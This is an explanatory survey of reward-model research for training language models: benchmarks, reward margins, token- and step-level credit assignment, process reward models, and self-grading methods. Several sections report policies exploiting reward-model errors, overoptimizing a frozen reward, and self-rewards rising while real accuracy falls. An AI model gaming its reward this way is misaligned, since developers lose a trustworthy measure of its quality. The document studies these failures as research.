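The original *RewardBench* (2024) tested both explicit reward models and the implicit rewards of DPO policies. Swamy and colleagues mention that the models at the top of its leaderboard also tended to be explicit. The benchmark has since become too easy to distinguish well between the best reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, on which leading models scored at least 20 points lower. Most of its questions have one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. URPO's score of 85.15 came from the older, easier test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the newer one to evaluate judges.

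An explicit Skywork reward model with 8 billion weights had the highest score in 2025, at 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that Malik and colleagues prompted to judge, scored 79.5. In mathematics, Gemini scored 89.8 and the Skywork model 77.6. A general model's judgment can therefore be competitive with a trained scalar head, but the two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which method is better.

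Malik and colleagues also trained their own explicit reward models under controlled conditions and found that the choice of starting model had a large effect. In mathematics, reward models based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct beat those based on Llama models with 70 billion weights. An explicit reward model evidently still depends on what its starting model already knows.

### Why accuracy doesn't predict the trained policy

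Ranking accuracy is a good guide to how well a reward model will perform when it only has to choose among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven standard benchmarks. The correlation between the models' RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the answers they chose was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

Accuracy predicted the results of PPO much less well. The researchers used 17 reward models to train copies of a policy that initially averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks. DPO on the same preference data reached 60.3. PPO reached about the same average with reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, provided the reward model suited the policy. Beyond a moderate level, greater accuracy brought little improvement.

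Some of the most accurate reward models hardly helped, mainly when the reward model and the policy had started from different versions of a language model, even within the Llama family. Reward models also did worse when they were trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy was. A built-in reward always comes from the same model as the policy, and a developer can get the same match by starting a separate reward model from a copy of the policy.

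*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

Accuracy measures whether a reward model scores the better answer higher, but not by how much. Suppose a policy writes a good answer and a bad answer with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1.0 and 0.9, and another scores them 1.0 and 0. Both have perfect accuracy. But in the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the expected gradient for the good answer's logit is p(1 − p) times the difference in reward, where p is the probability of the good answer. This is 0.025 for the first reward model and 0.25 for the second, so the policy initially learns ten times as fast from the second.

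This difference between two answers' scores is the reward margin. The reward variance measures how widely scores spread over the policy's answers, and it equals half the average squared margin between two random answers. It is 0.0025 for the first reward model in the example and 0.25 for the second. Razin and colleagues cite their earlier proof that when the variance is low, the average reward barely changes as the policy's weights change, which slows learning.

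Explicit models also produced larger margins, after adjusting for the overall spread of each model's scores. On UltraFeedback, the average margin was 1.01 for explicit models and 0.81 for implicit ones. Explicit models had larger margins even on mathematics and code, where implicit models ranked answers better, averaging 0.81 compared with 0.73. Margins may matter less with GRPO, which divides each group's advantages by their standard deviation, so multiplying every score by ten would not change the advantages.

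The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may clearly separate the good and bad answers in a benchmark but give nearly equal scores to everything a particular policy writes. Large margins can also be undesirable when the answers are equally correct. One section of RewardBench 2 has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A good reward model should have a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between "red" and "green", or training will teach the policy to favor one color for no reason.

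Reinforcement learning also searches more widely than choosing the best of 16 answers does. A reward model can rank 99 of 100 pairs correctly and still give its highest score to a bad answer, which the policy may then learn to write.

The most direct comparison is therefore to train a policy with each kind of reward. Lin and colleagues did this with Gemma 2B, starting from a policy already trained with DPO. In each of two further rounds, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best and worst, and DPO trained the policy on these pairs. The policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. The result covers only one small model and one benchmark, but here the explicit reward's advantage in ranking led to a better policy.

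## Assigning reward to particular words and steps

A reward model can rank whole answers correctly without showing which words made one answer better than another. Suppose a policy writes a 100-token answer with one wrong token, a date, and the answer scores below average for the prompt. GRPO then makes all 100 tokens less likely, including the 99 that were fine.

Training can still succeed. The harmless tokens also appear in answers that score well, so over many samples the increases and decreases in their probability roughly cancel. The wrong date appears mostly in answers that score badly, so its probability falls. This takes many samples, especially when answers are long. PPO's value model can help, but it has to learn from the same final scores.

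A developer could instead reward each word, sentence or step separately. These rewards can come from people or a model, but either way somebody has to decide how to divide the credit.

### What preference pairs leave open

Suppose a two-token answer has a total reward of −1. The rewards for its two tokens could be 0 and −1, −0.5 each, or 2 and −3. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the totals, so under all three splits, the probability that people prefer this answer to one with a total reward of 0 is σ(−1) ≈ 0.27. The splits therefore fit the preference data equally well.

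The same freedom exists in answers of any length. Choose any number Φ for each partial answer, and change each token's reward to

new reward = old reward + Φ(text including the token) − Φ(text before the token)

When the rewards are added up, each Φ in the middle of the answer appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. Only two terms remain: Φ for the finished answer, which can be set to 0, and Φ for the prompt, which is the same for both answers in a pair, so the predicted preference doesn't change. For example, rewards of (−0.5, −0.5) become (2, −3) if Φ after the first token is 2.5, and (0, −1) if it is 0.5.

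This is potential-based shaping. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1999 proof that two rewards related in this way have the same best policy. The split can still affect how quickly training finds that policy. For example, with (2, −3), the first token looks like a success until the penalty arrives one token later.

One sensible choice for Φ is the average final reward of the answers the policy would write from that point on. A token's reward is then the change it makes to the expected final reward, which is the advantage that PPO uses its value model to estimate. This change depends on which policy finishes the answer, because a strong policy may recover from a bad token that would ruin a weak policy's answer.

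### Faults that no single word carries

Some faults, such as leaving the main point out of a summary, don't belong to any one token. If each token's reward is the change in the expected result, much of the penalty falls on the token that ends the summary, because until then the policy could still have added the missing point. This penalty makes the policy less likely to stop there but doesn't identify what it should have added.

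*Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) handles omissions with an additional score. Its reward model scores each step of a note about a patient's visit, and also how completely the note covers each medical problem. In one example, the plan for a patient with neck strain left out an MRI scan, and the model penalized this in the completeness score, which was 0.11 out of 1. *BioPRM* (2026), which checks laboratory protocols in biology, also evaluates both the individual steps and the whole protocol.

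Contradictions are another difficult case. Suppose a letter announces a meeting on Tuesday in its first paragraph and on Wednesday in its last. Changing either day would remove the contradiction. A reward model that can only check consistency will lower its score at "Wednesday", since the letter was consistent until then, even if Wednesday is the right day.

An early choice in a proof can make success impossible without being false. For example, the writer might use induction on the wrong variable, then make a series of valid steps that don't lead to a proof. Someone checking whether each step is true would find no error. But if the writer is unlikely to turn back, the chance of success drops as soon as they choose that variable.

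### People marking spans

The 2020 objection to scoring whole summaries assumed that people can point to bad tokens. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested something close to that assumption in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Google's T5-large answered ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each one, and workers marked the errors in its answers. The workers highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text with wrong or unverifiable facts. They recorded missing information only for the answer as a whole.

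Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. They agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and on whether part of a sentence, set off by commas or semicolons, was irrelevant. Wu and colleagues therefore trained their reward models on these larger units instead of on tokens.

One method combines three reward models. The first gives +1 to each part of a sentence that it classifies as relevant and −1 to each part that it classifies as irrelevant. The second gives each sentence +1 if it classifies the facts as correct and −1 if it doesn't. The third scores the completeness of the whole response at the end. The three scores have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3, in that order. Before the completeness score is added, a sentence with two relevant parts and a false fact gets 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 1.1 if the fact is correct.

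For comparison, the same workers ranked four answers to each question, and Wu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the resulting preferences. Marking one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65 per question, as did ranking four. The marks for about 2,800 training questions therefore cost roughly $4,600. Writing a good answer takes about 15 minutes.

The policy trained on marked errors made fewer errors of both kinds than the policy trained on preferences. In 200 comparisons, people judged its answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Overall, they preferred its answer 61 times and the other policy's 49 times, with 90 ties, a smaller lead that could be due to chance.

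The experiment changed the kind of label as well as the position of the reward, so clearer labels could explain some of the improvement. People agreed with one another more often about particular errors than about which answer was better. The preference model picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model was right 70.9% of the time on its narrower question.

Separate rewards also have to be balanced against one another. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages, which made answers about 76% longer.

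### People marking steps in mathematics

Mathematical solutions divide more naturally into steps. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model is trained only on whether the final answer is right. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI compared the two in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

Labelers read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written and marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. A neutral label could mean that a step was valid but a poor suggestion, which includes some of the early choices that cause a proof to fail. In most of the work, labelers stopped at the first negative step. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

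Lightman and colleagues don't report what their labels cost, but at half a minute per label and $20 an hour, 800,000 labels would cost about $133,000. To make better use of the labelers' time, they mostly chose solutions that had a wrong final answer but scored well with the current process reward model. In a simulation, this kind of selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

In the main phase of labeling, 13% of the solutions reached the right answer, but 74% of the labeled steps were correct. An outcome label treats every step in a failed solution as part of the failure. On hard problems, most solutions contain an error, so learning that one more is wrong adds little information.

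The process reward model outputs the probability that each step is correct, and the score for the whole solution is the product of these probabilities. A solution with three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.16. The researchers used this score to pick one of many solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions were right on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above both the outcome reward model and majority voting. On recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, the process reward model reached 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and majority voting 61.3%.

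The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with smaller ones. They used the large process reward model in place of human labelers and trained each small model on the same solutions with a different kind of label. Step labels produced better reward models at every amount of data, even when the large model also supplied the outcome labels, which therefore didn't reward correct answers reached through bad reasoning.

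This is good evidence that labels on steps help a reward model learn. Step labels add information only for incorrect solutions, where they give the position of the first error, so the advantage must come from that. But the experiments never used the reward models to train a policy. In a 2022 study of grade-school mathematics by Uesato and colleagues, process and outcome supervision led to similar error rates. Lightman and colleagues attribute the difference from their own results to the much smaller number of step labels in that study.

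### Why DeepSeek set process rewards aside

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Intermediate steps are also hard to check for correctness, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Finally, a process reward model has the same problems with reward hacking and retraining as DeepSeek's other learned reward models.

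DeepSeek found that a process reward model was good at choosing among finished answers and guiding a search, which agrees with OpenAI's results. But during large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was small compared with the extra computation it required. DeepSeek gives no measurements for this and cautions that the failure doesn't prove the method can't work.

Reasoning models like R1 often correct their own earlier steps, which raises a further problem. Marking every step from the first error onward as wrong suits a solution that never recovers, but in a long chain of reasoning it could penalize a useful attempt that led to the right answer.

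Later work supports some of DeepSeek's concerns. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process rewards can exploit systematic errors in those rewards. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that process reward models typically did poorly on problems harder than those in the common benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, and worse than general language models prompted to criticize each step.

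*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) avoids the need for step labels by checking steps with a program instead of a learned model. Each building block of a solution declares its input and output types, and the program checks that these declarations hold. This leaves the model being trained less to exploit, but it requires solutions built from such blocks.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a verifier to think through a solution and then predict whether the result is correct. The training rewards only the prediction. The verifier should still learn to check the intermediate steps if they determine the result and it can't predict the result without thinking about them.

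### Token rewards from DPO's probabilities

A policy trained with DPO already has a score for every token, β log(policy / reference). Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO in 2023 by treating the whole answer as a single choice. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a choice and show that, for the best policy,

β log(policy / reference) = r(token) + V(text including the token) − V(text before the token)

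Here V is the reward the best policy can expect from that point on, after the KL penalty. The right side is the token's own reward plus a potential-based shift, with V as the potential. If two ways of splitting a reward across tokens differ only by such a shift, they therefore lead to the same DPO scores.

Suppose an answer has one token left to write, the reference model gives each of two tokens a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.1. One token would make the answer worth −1 and the other 0. The value before the choice is 0.1 × log(0.5 × e^(−10) + 0.5 × e⁰) = −0.07, so the bad token gets a reward of −1 − (−0.07) = −0.93. If both tokens led to −1, the value before the choice would be −1 and both tokens would get a reward of 0. The negative reward would go to an earlier token that had made a good ending impossible.

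This seems to be the right way to assign credit, but it describes the best policy, which real training only approximates. If the preference data covered every possible answer, they would determine the policy and therefore its score for each token. But with limited pairs, many policies fit the data equally well and can assign blame to different tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can do "some type of credit assignment". They also found that beam search, which keeps several probable continuations at each step instead of one, improved a DPO policy's answers. This shows that the probabilities help find good answers, but it doesn't test whether the scores are low for the words that make an answer bad.

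*Se-DPO* (2026) gives a reason for caution, because the tokens with the largest implicit rewards changed during DPO training. The ranking of tokens by reward size moved closer to the final ranking as training went on, but the top fifth overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. In a related method that learns a separate credit for each token, the overlap between early and late training was 33.6%, compared with 20% expected by chance, so stopping early would have credited mostly different tokens.

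ImplicitPRM, a method from 2024, trains a reward model whose output is the log-ratio between two language models. The sum of the log-ratios of the tokens in a step serves as the process reward for that step. Training requires labels for whole answers but not for individual steps.

### Models that mark or correct text

A language model can also do the marking. In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Dense Rewards from Language Model Critic*, Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to mark good and bad spans in text written by GPT-2 Large. The prompt contains a description of the task and the text to be marked, usually with three examples, and may include the score for the whole text. Each token in a good span gets +1 and each token in a bad span gets −1, multiplied by a small weight. The last token still gets the ordinary reward as well.

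Suppose a film review praises the visuals in two tokens, criticizes the story in three, and gets −2 from a sentiment classifier. With a weight of 0.2, the two tokens of praise get 0.2 each and the three tokens of criticism get −0.2 each. The last token also gets the classifier's −2.

Cao and colleagues compared this with PPO using only the final reward. When continuing negative passages, the policy trained with the marks produced positive text 59.1% of the time, compared with 54.1% without them. In a task that required avoiding offensive language, the marks lowered the average toxicity of the worst of 25 continuations from 0.179 to 0.125. The policy trained with the marks also wrote summaries of Reddit posts that scored higher with a reward model trained on human preferences, and five human raters judged them better in coverage, coherence and especially accuracy.

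Llama 2 with 7 billion weights could serve as its own critic. Its toxicity score fell to 0.176 when it was trained with its own feedback, compared with 0.276 for ordinary PPO. The critic stayed frozen during training and an external classifier still supplied the final reward, so the model only partly graded itself.

*Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2025) derives token-level rewards from ordinary preference pairs, without a stronger critic. It trains a language model to rewrite each rejected answer as the preferred one and to copy the preferred answer unchanged. During reinforcement learning, this model writes a corrected version of the policy's answer. Each token gets +1 until the answer first differs from the correction. From that point on, a token gets −1 if it differs from the one the reward model would have written next, and 0 if it matches.

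Suppose each word is one token, the policy writes "Paris is the capital of Canada and very old", and the correction replaces "Canada" with "France". The first five tokens get +1, "Canada" gets −1, and the last three get 0 if the reward model would have continued the same way. The method can also penalize a correct answer for its wording, because it treats any difference from the correction as an error.

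The positive scores were necessary. An empty answer has no wrong tokens to penalize, and when Zhou and colleagues used only the negative scores, Gemma 2B wrote nothing 68.5% of the time and Llama 2 7B 86% of the time.

### Predicting the result from a partial answer

Other methods train a reward model to estimate, partway through an answer, how the answer will turn out. Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, do this with the model's internal representations. During training, they choose two points in a preferred answer and make the representation at the earlier point more similar to the one at the later point. They also choose one point in the preferred answer and one in the rejected answer, and make the representations at those points less similar. At the same time, they train the score for the whole answer with the usual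 Bradley-Terry loss.

The researchers average the representations at the ends of the preferred answers in the training data and call this average the goal. They rate a partial answer as more promising the more similar its current representation is to the goal.

This helped eliminate bad solutions. The researchers had a model write 50 solutions to each problem. Discarding those whose similarity to the goal fell below zero raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 84.8% to 86.0% on GSM8K and from 55.6% to 59.6% on MATH. Stopping each bad solution at its first negative value would have saved about 56% of the tokens on MATH.

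Nath and colleagues also trained a policy with PPO on the reward model's scores, and it did 1.7 percentage points better on average than one trained with an ordinary reward model. But PPO used only the score for the finished solution, so the gain came from better scores, not from rewards for individual tokens. The evidence that the reward model can locate errors is two printed examples. In one, the similarity drops where the solution multiplies the price of a dozen donuts by 12.

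Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, works directly with the scores. A scalar head can produce a number at every token, but ordinary training uses only the last one, and the rest are close to noise. Nikulkov, who works at Meta, adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = Bradley-Terry loss + 0.01 × Σ (score now − final score)² + 0.1 × Σ (score now − next score)²

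The sums run over the tokens of both answers. The first new term pulls each intermediate score toward the final one. If answers with the same opening end with scores of 1.0 and 0.2 equally often, the squared error is smallest when the score for the opening is their average, 0.6. The second penalizes jumps between the scores of neighboring tokens. In both terms, training adjusts only the earlier score and treats the later one as fixed, which protects the accuracy of the final score.

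These are also the two standard ways to train a value model, so the resulting reward model is also a value model. Each token's contribution is the score after it minus the score before it. In one example, the model reads a list of Fibonacci numbers with a 10 in place of an 8. The score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the model reads the later numbers, which are correct.

To measure this on a larger scale, Nikulkov cut both answers in a pair in half and tested how often each reward model still preferred the right one. The table shows accuracy in percent:

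| Starting model | Reward model | Half answers | Whole answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Ordinary | 52.3 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | ImplicitPRM | 75.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Nikulkov's | 57.6 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | Ordinary | 60.1 | 93.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | ImplicitPRM | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | Nikulkov's | 88.9 | 93.6 |

With the smaller model, ImplicitPRM's log-ratios judged half-finished answers more accurately than Nikulkov's reward model did, but ranked whole answers less accurately. Razin and colleagues also found that implicit rewards ranked whole answers less accurately on chat data. At 32 billion parameters, Nikulkov's reward model was more accurate on both half-finished and whole answers.

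A reward model that judges half an answer correctly may not have identified the word that made it good or bad, because it could recognize the better answer from its general style. Its predictions also assume that the rest of the answer will resemble the training data, but a policy's answers change as it trains.

Nikulkov suggests adding up the token rewards over a sentence or step, because single-token rewards may be too noisy for training. In 2025, Yin and colleagues divided answers into segments of several tokens and gave each segment its own reward. Rewarding whole phrases also fits how Wu and colleagues' workers agreed on errors.

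### Better attribution or faster learning

The 1999 proof about shaping shows that the best policy stays the same if a method only moves a fixed total reward between tokens in the way the proof covers. Such a method can only help training reach that policy sooner. If a run with a new method ends with a better policy than a run without it, either the run without it had not reached its best policy or the total reward also changed.

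Wu and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to moving the reward without changing its total. They trained GPT-2 Large to avoid offensive language, using the toxicity classifier Perspective. One policy got a single score at the end, while the other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before the sentence was added minus its toxicity afterward. If toxicity goes from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.6, the two sentences get −0.1 and −0.5. These rewards add up to −0.6, the negative of the final toxicity, so the two policies' total rewards differed only by a constant.

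Rewarding each sentence lowered toxicity much faster than giving the whole text a single score. Toxicity fell from 0.192 before training to 0.081 with sentence rewards, compared with 0.130 with the single score, and the text was also more fluent. Both methods had the same goal, but the model learned faster with sentence rewards because each penalty was applied at the sentence that caused it. This took more computation, since the classifier had to run on each partial text as well as the whole.

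The marks in Cao and colleagues' method change the total reward. In the film review example, they add 0.4 and subtract 0.6, which turns −2 into −2.2. A policy could raise its reward by writing longer passages of praise, even if the classifier's score stayed the same. On the toxicity task, the critic's marks alone worked better than the classifier's score alone, so the critic also supplied new information about quality.

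To test whether placement mattered, Cao and colleagues put marks on random tokens, in about the same proportion as the critic had. These brought no improvement, which rules out that just any extra reward along the way would help. But random marks also contain no information about quality, so a stricter test of placement would keep the critic's total for each answer and give it all to the last token. The policy trained with the critic's marks also did better than ordinary PPO for the same amount of computation, including the critic's.

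Zhou and colleagues made this comparison. They trained one policy on the reward model's separate token scores and another on the sum of the same scores. The table shows the win rate against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by GPT-4:

| Task and policy | Ordinary reward model | Sum of token scores | Separate token scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries, Gemma 2B | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
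| Dialogue summaries, Llama 2 7B | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Safety, Gemma 2B | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Safety, Llama 2 7B | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

On summaries, nearly all of the improvement came from using a different reward model. Separate token scores added only 0.03 to the win rate there, but 0.17 on safety. They also made the policy less likely to refuse everything, which is an easy way to avoid unsafe answers. A single low score for an unsafe answer doesn't identify which part to change, while token scores can penalize the unsafe parts without penalizing the harmless ones. The uncertainty in these win rates is large (0.11 to 0.25), so the safety result is only suggestive.

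Nikulkov's experiments with PPO suggest the opposite. The reward model that could judge partial answers also supplied the value estimates, either unchanged or with a small adapter. It was accurate from the first step, whereas an ordinary value model needed 20 to 30 steps to catch up. Yet the better estimates didn't produce a better policy. When a language model compared the two policies, the one trained with the adapter version won 33.7% of the time and the ordinary one 34.3%. Using the frozen reward model for both jobs did reduce peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19%.

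None of these experiments checks directly whether the reward falls on the right step. ProcessBench does, by testing whether a model can find the errors in mathematical solutions. The table shows F1 scores, which penalize both missed errors and false alarms, as reported by Nikulkov:

| Reward model | Labels | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion weights | steps | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
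| Nikulkov's, 8 billion weights | whole answers | 68.9 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM, 8 billion weights | whole answers | 72.1 | 26.7 | 43.2 |

The model trained on step labels is nine times as large, so the labels can't account for the whole difference. But the two smaller models did much worse on the competition problems in Omni-MATH than on the school problems in GSM8K. Labels for whole answers can teach a reward model something about where errors occur, but these two models usually failed to locate the errors on hard problems.

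## Whether a model can be trusted to supply its own reward

A reward that ranks answers accurately before training can become misleading as the policy learns to score highly on it. A frozen reward model makes the same mistakes throughout training, so the policy can learn to exploit them over thousands of batches. Supporters of self-grading expect a model that both answers and grades to avoid this problem by improving at both.

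The argument against letting a model supply its own reward is that it is likely to make the same mistakes when grading answers as when writing them. If it has learned a false statement, it will write the statement and then mark it correct. Its grading standards can also shift, so its score can rise while its answers get no better.

How easily a model's own reward becomes unreliable during training depends on the method. URPO doesn't reward the model for grading itself generously, because it trains grading only on preference data with known rankings. However, training the model's answers could still gradually distort its grading as a side effect. Other methods use the model's own confidence as the reward, so training can raise the reward just by making the model more confident.

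### Overoptimization of a frozen reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how a frozen reward model fails in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge the policy's answers at every stage would have taken too much labor, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on those labels. They then trained policies on a smaller model's scores and checked the results with the gold model.

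The smaller model's score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimization. For reinforcement learning, the gold score roughly followed the formula

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. The gold score climbs to 1.79 at a KL divergence of about 20, drops to 0.79 at 100, and is back at its starting value of 0 at about 148.

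Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak gold score, but the KL penalty didn't. At any given distance from the starting model, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, so in this experiment the penalty did no more than stopping training early would have.

Gao and colleagues also found that a policy with 6 billion weights didn't overoptimize more than one with 1.2 billion. NVIDIA, however, recently found that its more capable policies exploited the reward model more. Gao's 2022 comparison covered only two sizes of policy, both small by present standards.

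Removing the separate reward model doesn't eliminate overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found a similar rise and fall in quality with DPO, whose reward is built into the policy.

These results are a good reason to update the reward during training, but a developer can do that with a separate reward model, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019 when they retrained theirs on new human labels. The case for self-grading depends on the stronger claim that a model can keep grading its own answers well enough as they improve, with few or no new outside judgments.

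### Rewards from agreement and confidence

Several methods from 2025 are an extreme test of this claim because they use no outside judgments. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Suppose it solves a problem eight times and gets 12 five times, 15 twice and 20 once. The five solutions that end in 12 get a reward of 1, and the other three get 0. If the correct answer is 15, training makes the model less likely to give it.

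A method called Intuitor instead rewards the model's confidence, which it calculates without using the correct answer. At each token, it measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. The reward is the average of these distances over the answer. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities give a distance of 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 2.08.

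Both methods assume that the model is more often right when it is confident or consistent. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show what follows if this is false. They start from the formula for the best policy that DPO also uses. If p is the probability of the majority answer, then training until the policy is the best one for the current reward changes it to

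new p = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, one full step raises the probability of a majority answer from 0.6 to 0.80, and a second raises it to 0.92. An answer that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.20 and then to 0.08, even if it is correct. Real updates cover only part of a full step, but He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability still approaches 1 as long as the majority answer stays the same and each update makes it more likely. They call this sharpening and extend the analysis to confidence rewards.

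### Early gains, then collapse

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, majority voting worked as well as rewards based on the correct answers, and sometimes better. Later, accuracy fell on three sets of competition problems while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

The researchers tried five such rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per problem. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

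The way training failed depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short. Rewarding low uncertainty per token made them repetitive, since repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and Intuitor's reward worked the longest before training failed.

To see whether the early gains came from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained the model on one problem at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 of 25 cases, training only strengthened the model's existing tendency to get the problem right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct.

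However, strengthening a wrong answer to one problem sometimes helped the model solve another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong and trained on each separately. The model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on. It already tended to be more confident in correct solutions to those two, so becoming more confident in general helped.

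Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues found that training was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but with 512 or more, the reward consistently rose while accuracy fell. They therefore recommend these rewards mainly for brief training on a small set of problems from the subject at hand.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation. A change to the model's weights that affects only one problem gets a small share of the training signal, and that share shrinks as the number of problems grows. A change that affects every problem, such as a general tendency to answer "2", gets the signal from all of them. If such a change grows quickly enough, the model ends up giving the same answer to everything, and every vote is unanimous.

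In Ding's simplified model, this happens when the number of problems exceeds roughly

ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random tilt toward one answer, λ is how strongly the shared change affects each problem, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. If δ is 0.01, G is 0.5 and λ is 0.2, the limit is about 230 problems. Halving λ raises the limit to about 920.

Ding also trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use. Removing the shared change prevented the collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. But the theory's predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. The experiments support the mechanism better than they support the exact threshold.

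Some kinds of self-grading may avoid the collapse seen with confidence rewards. He and colleagues also tested a method in which the model verifies solutions to problems that are much easier to check than to solve. Performance kept improving without the same collapse, though they describe this evidence as preliminary.

### Gains from random rewards

The early gains are also hard to interpret, because some models improve when trained with rewards that contain no information. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO and random rewards. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on the correct answer. Majority voting brought 27.1 points, only 5.7 more than random rewards, so the vote can't be credited with the whole gain.

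Other model families, such as Llama and OLMo 2, improved little or got worse with random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, describes three competing explanations for the gains in the Qwen models.

GRPO's clipping, which it takes from PPO, can favor tokens that were already likely, even when rewards are random. The usual upper limit is 1.2 times a token's previous probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. According to *Spurious Rewards*, this strengthens useful behaviors from pretraining, such as reasoning in code in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

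Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete 3.8%. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports signs of memorized test problems in Qwen3-8B too.

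Another view is that a strong enough model can improve when trained on random rewards, whatever its family, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives some evidence that the starting model matters. In 16 paired runs, two versions of OLMo 2 trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, and one version gained more on average. Luck in which answers got rewarded therefore can't explain the difference.

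The explanations may all be partly right. In any case, a rise in accuracy on an old benchmark is weak evidence that a model learned anything from its own reward, unless the experiment compares that reward with random ones.

Tests on fresh problems provide better evidence. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct write its own arithmetic and algebra questions and learn from majority votes on the answers. Accuracy on newly generated multiplication problems rose from 79.1% to 94.8%, compared with 82.6% when the reward depended only on the format of the answer. Accuracy on algebra rose from 44.0% to 60.0%, but the format reward alone raised it to 55.3%.

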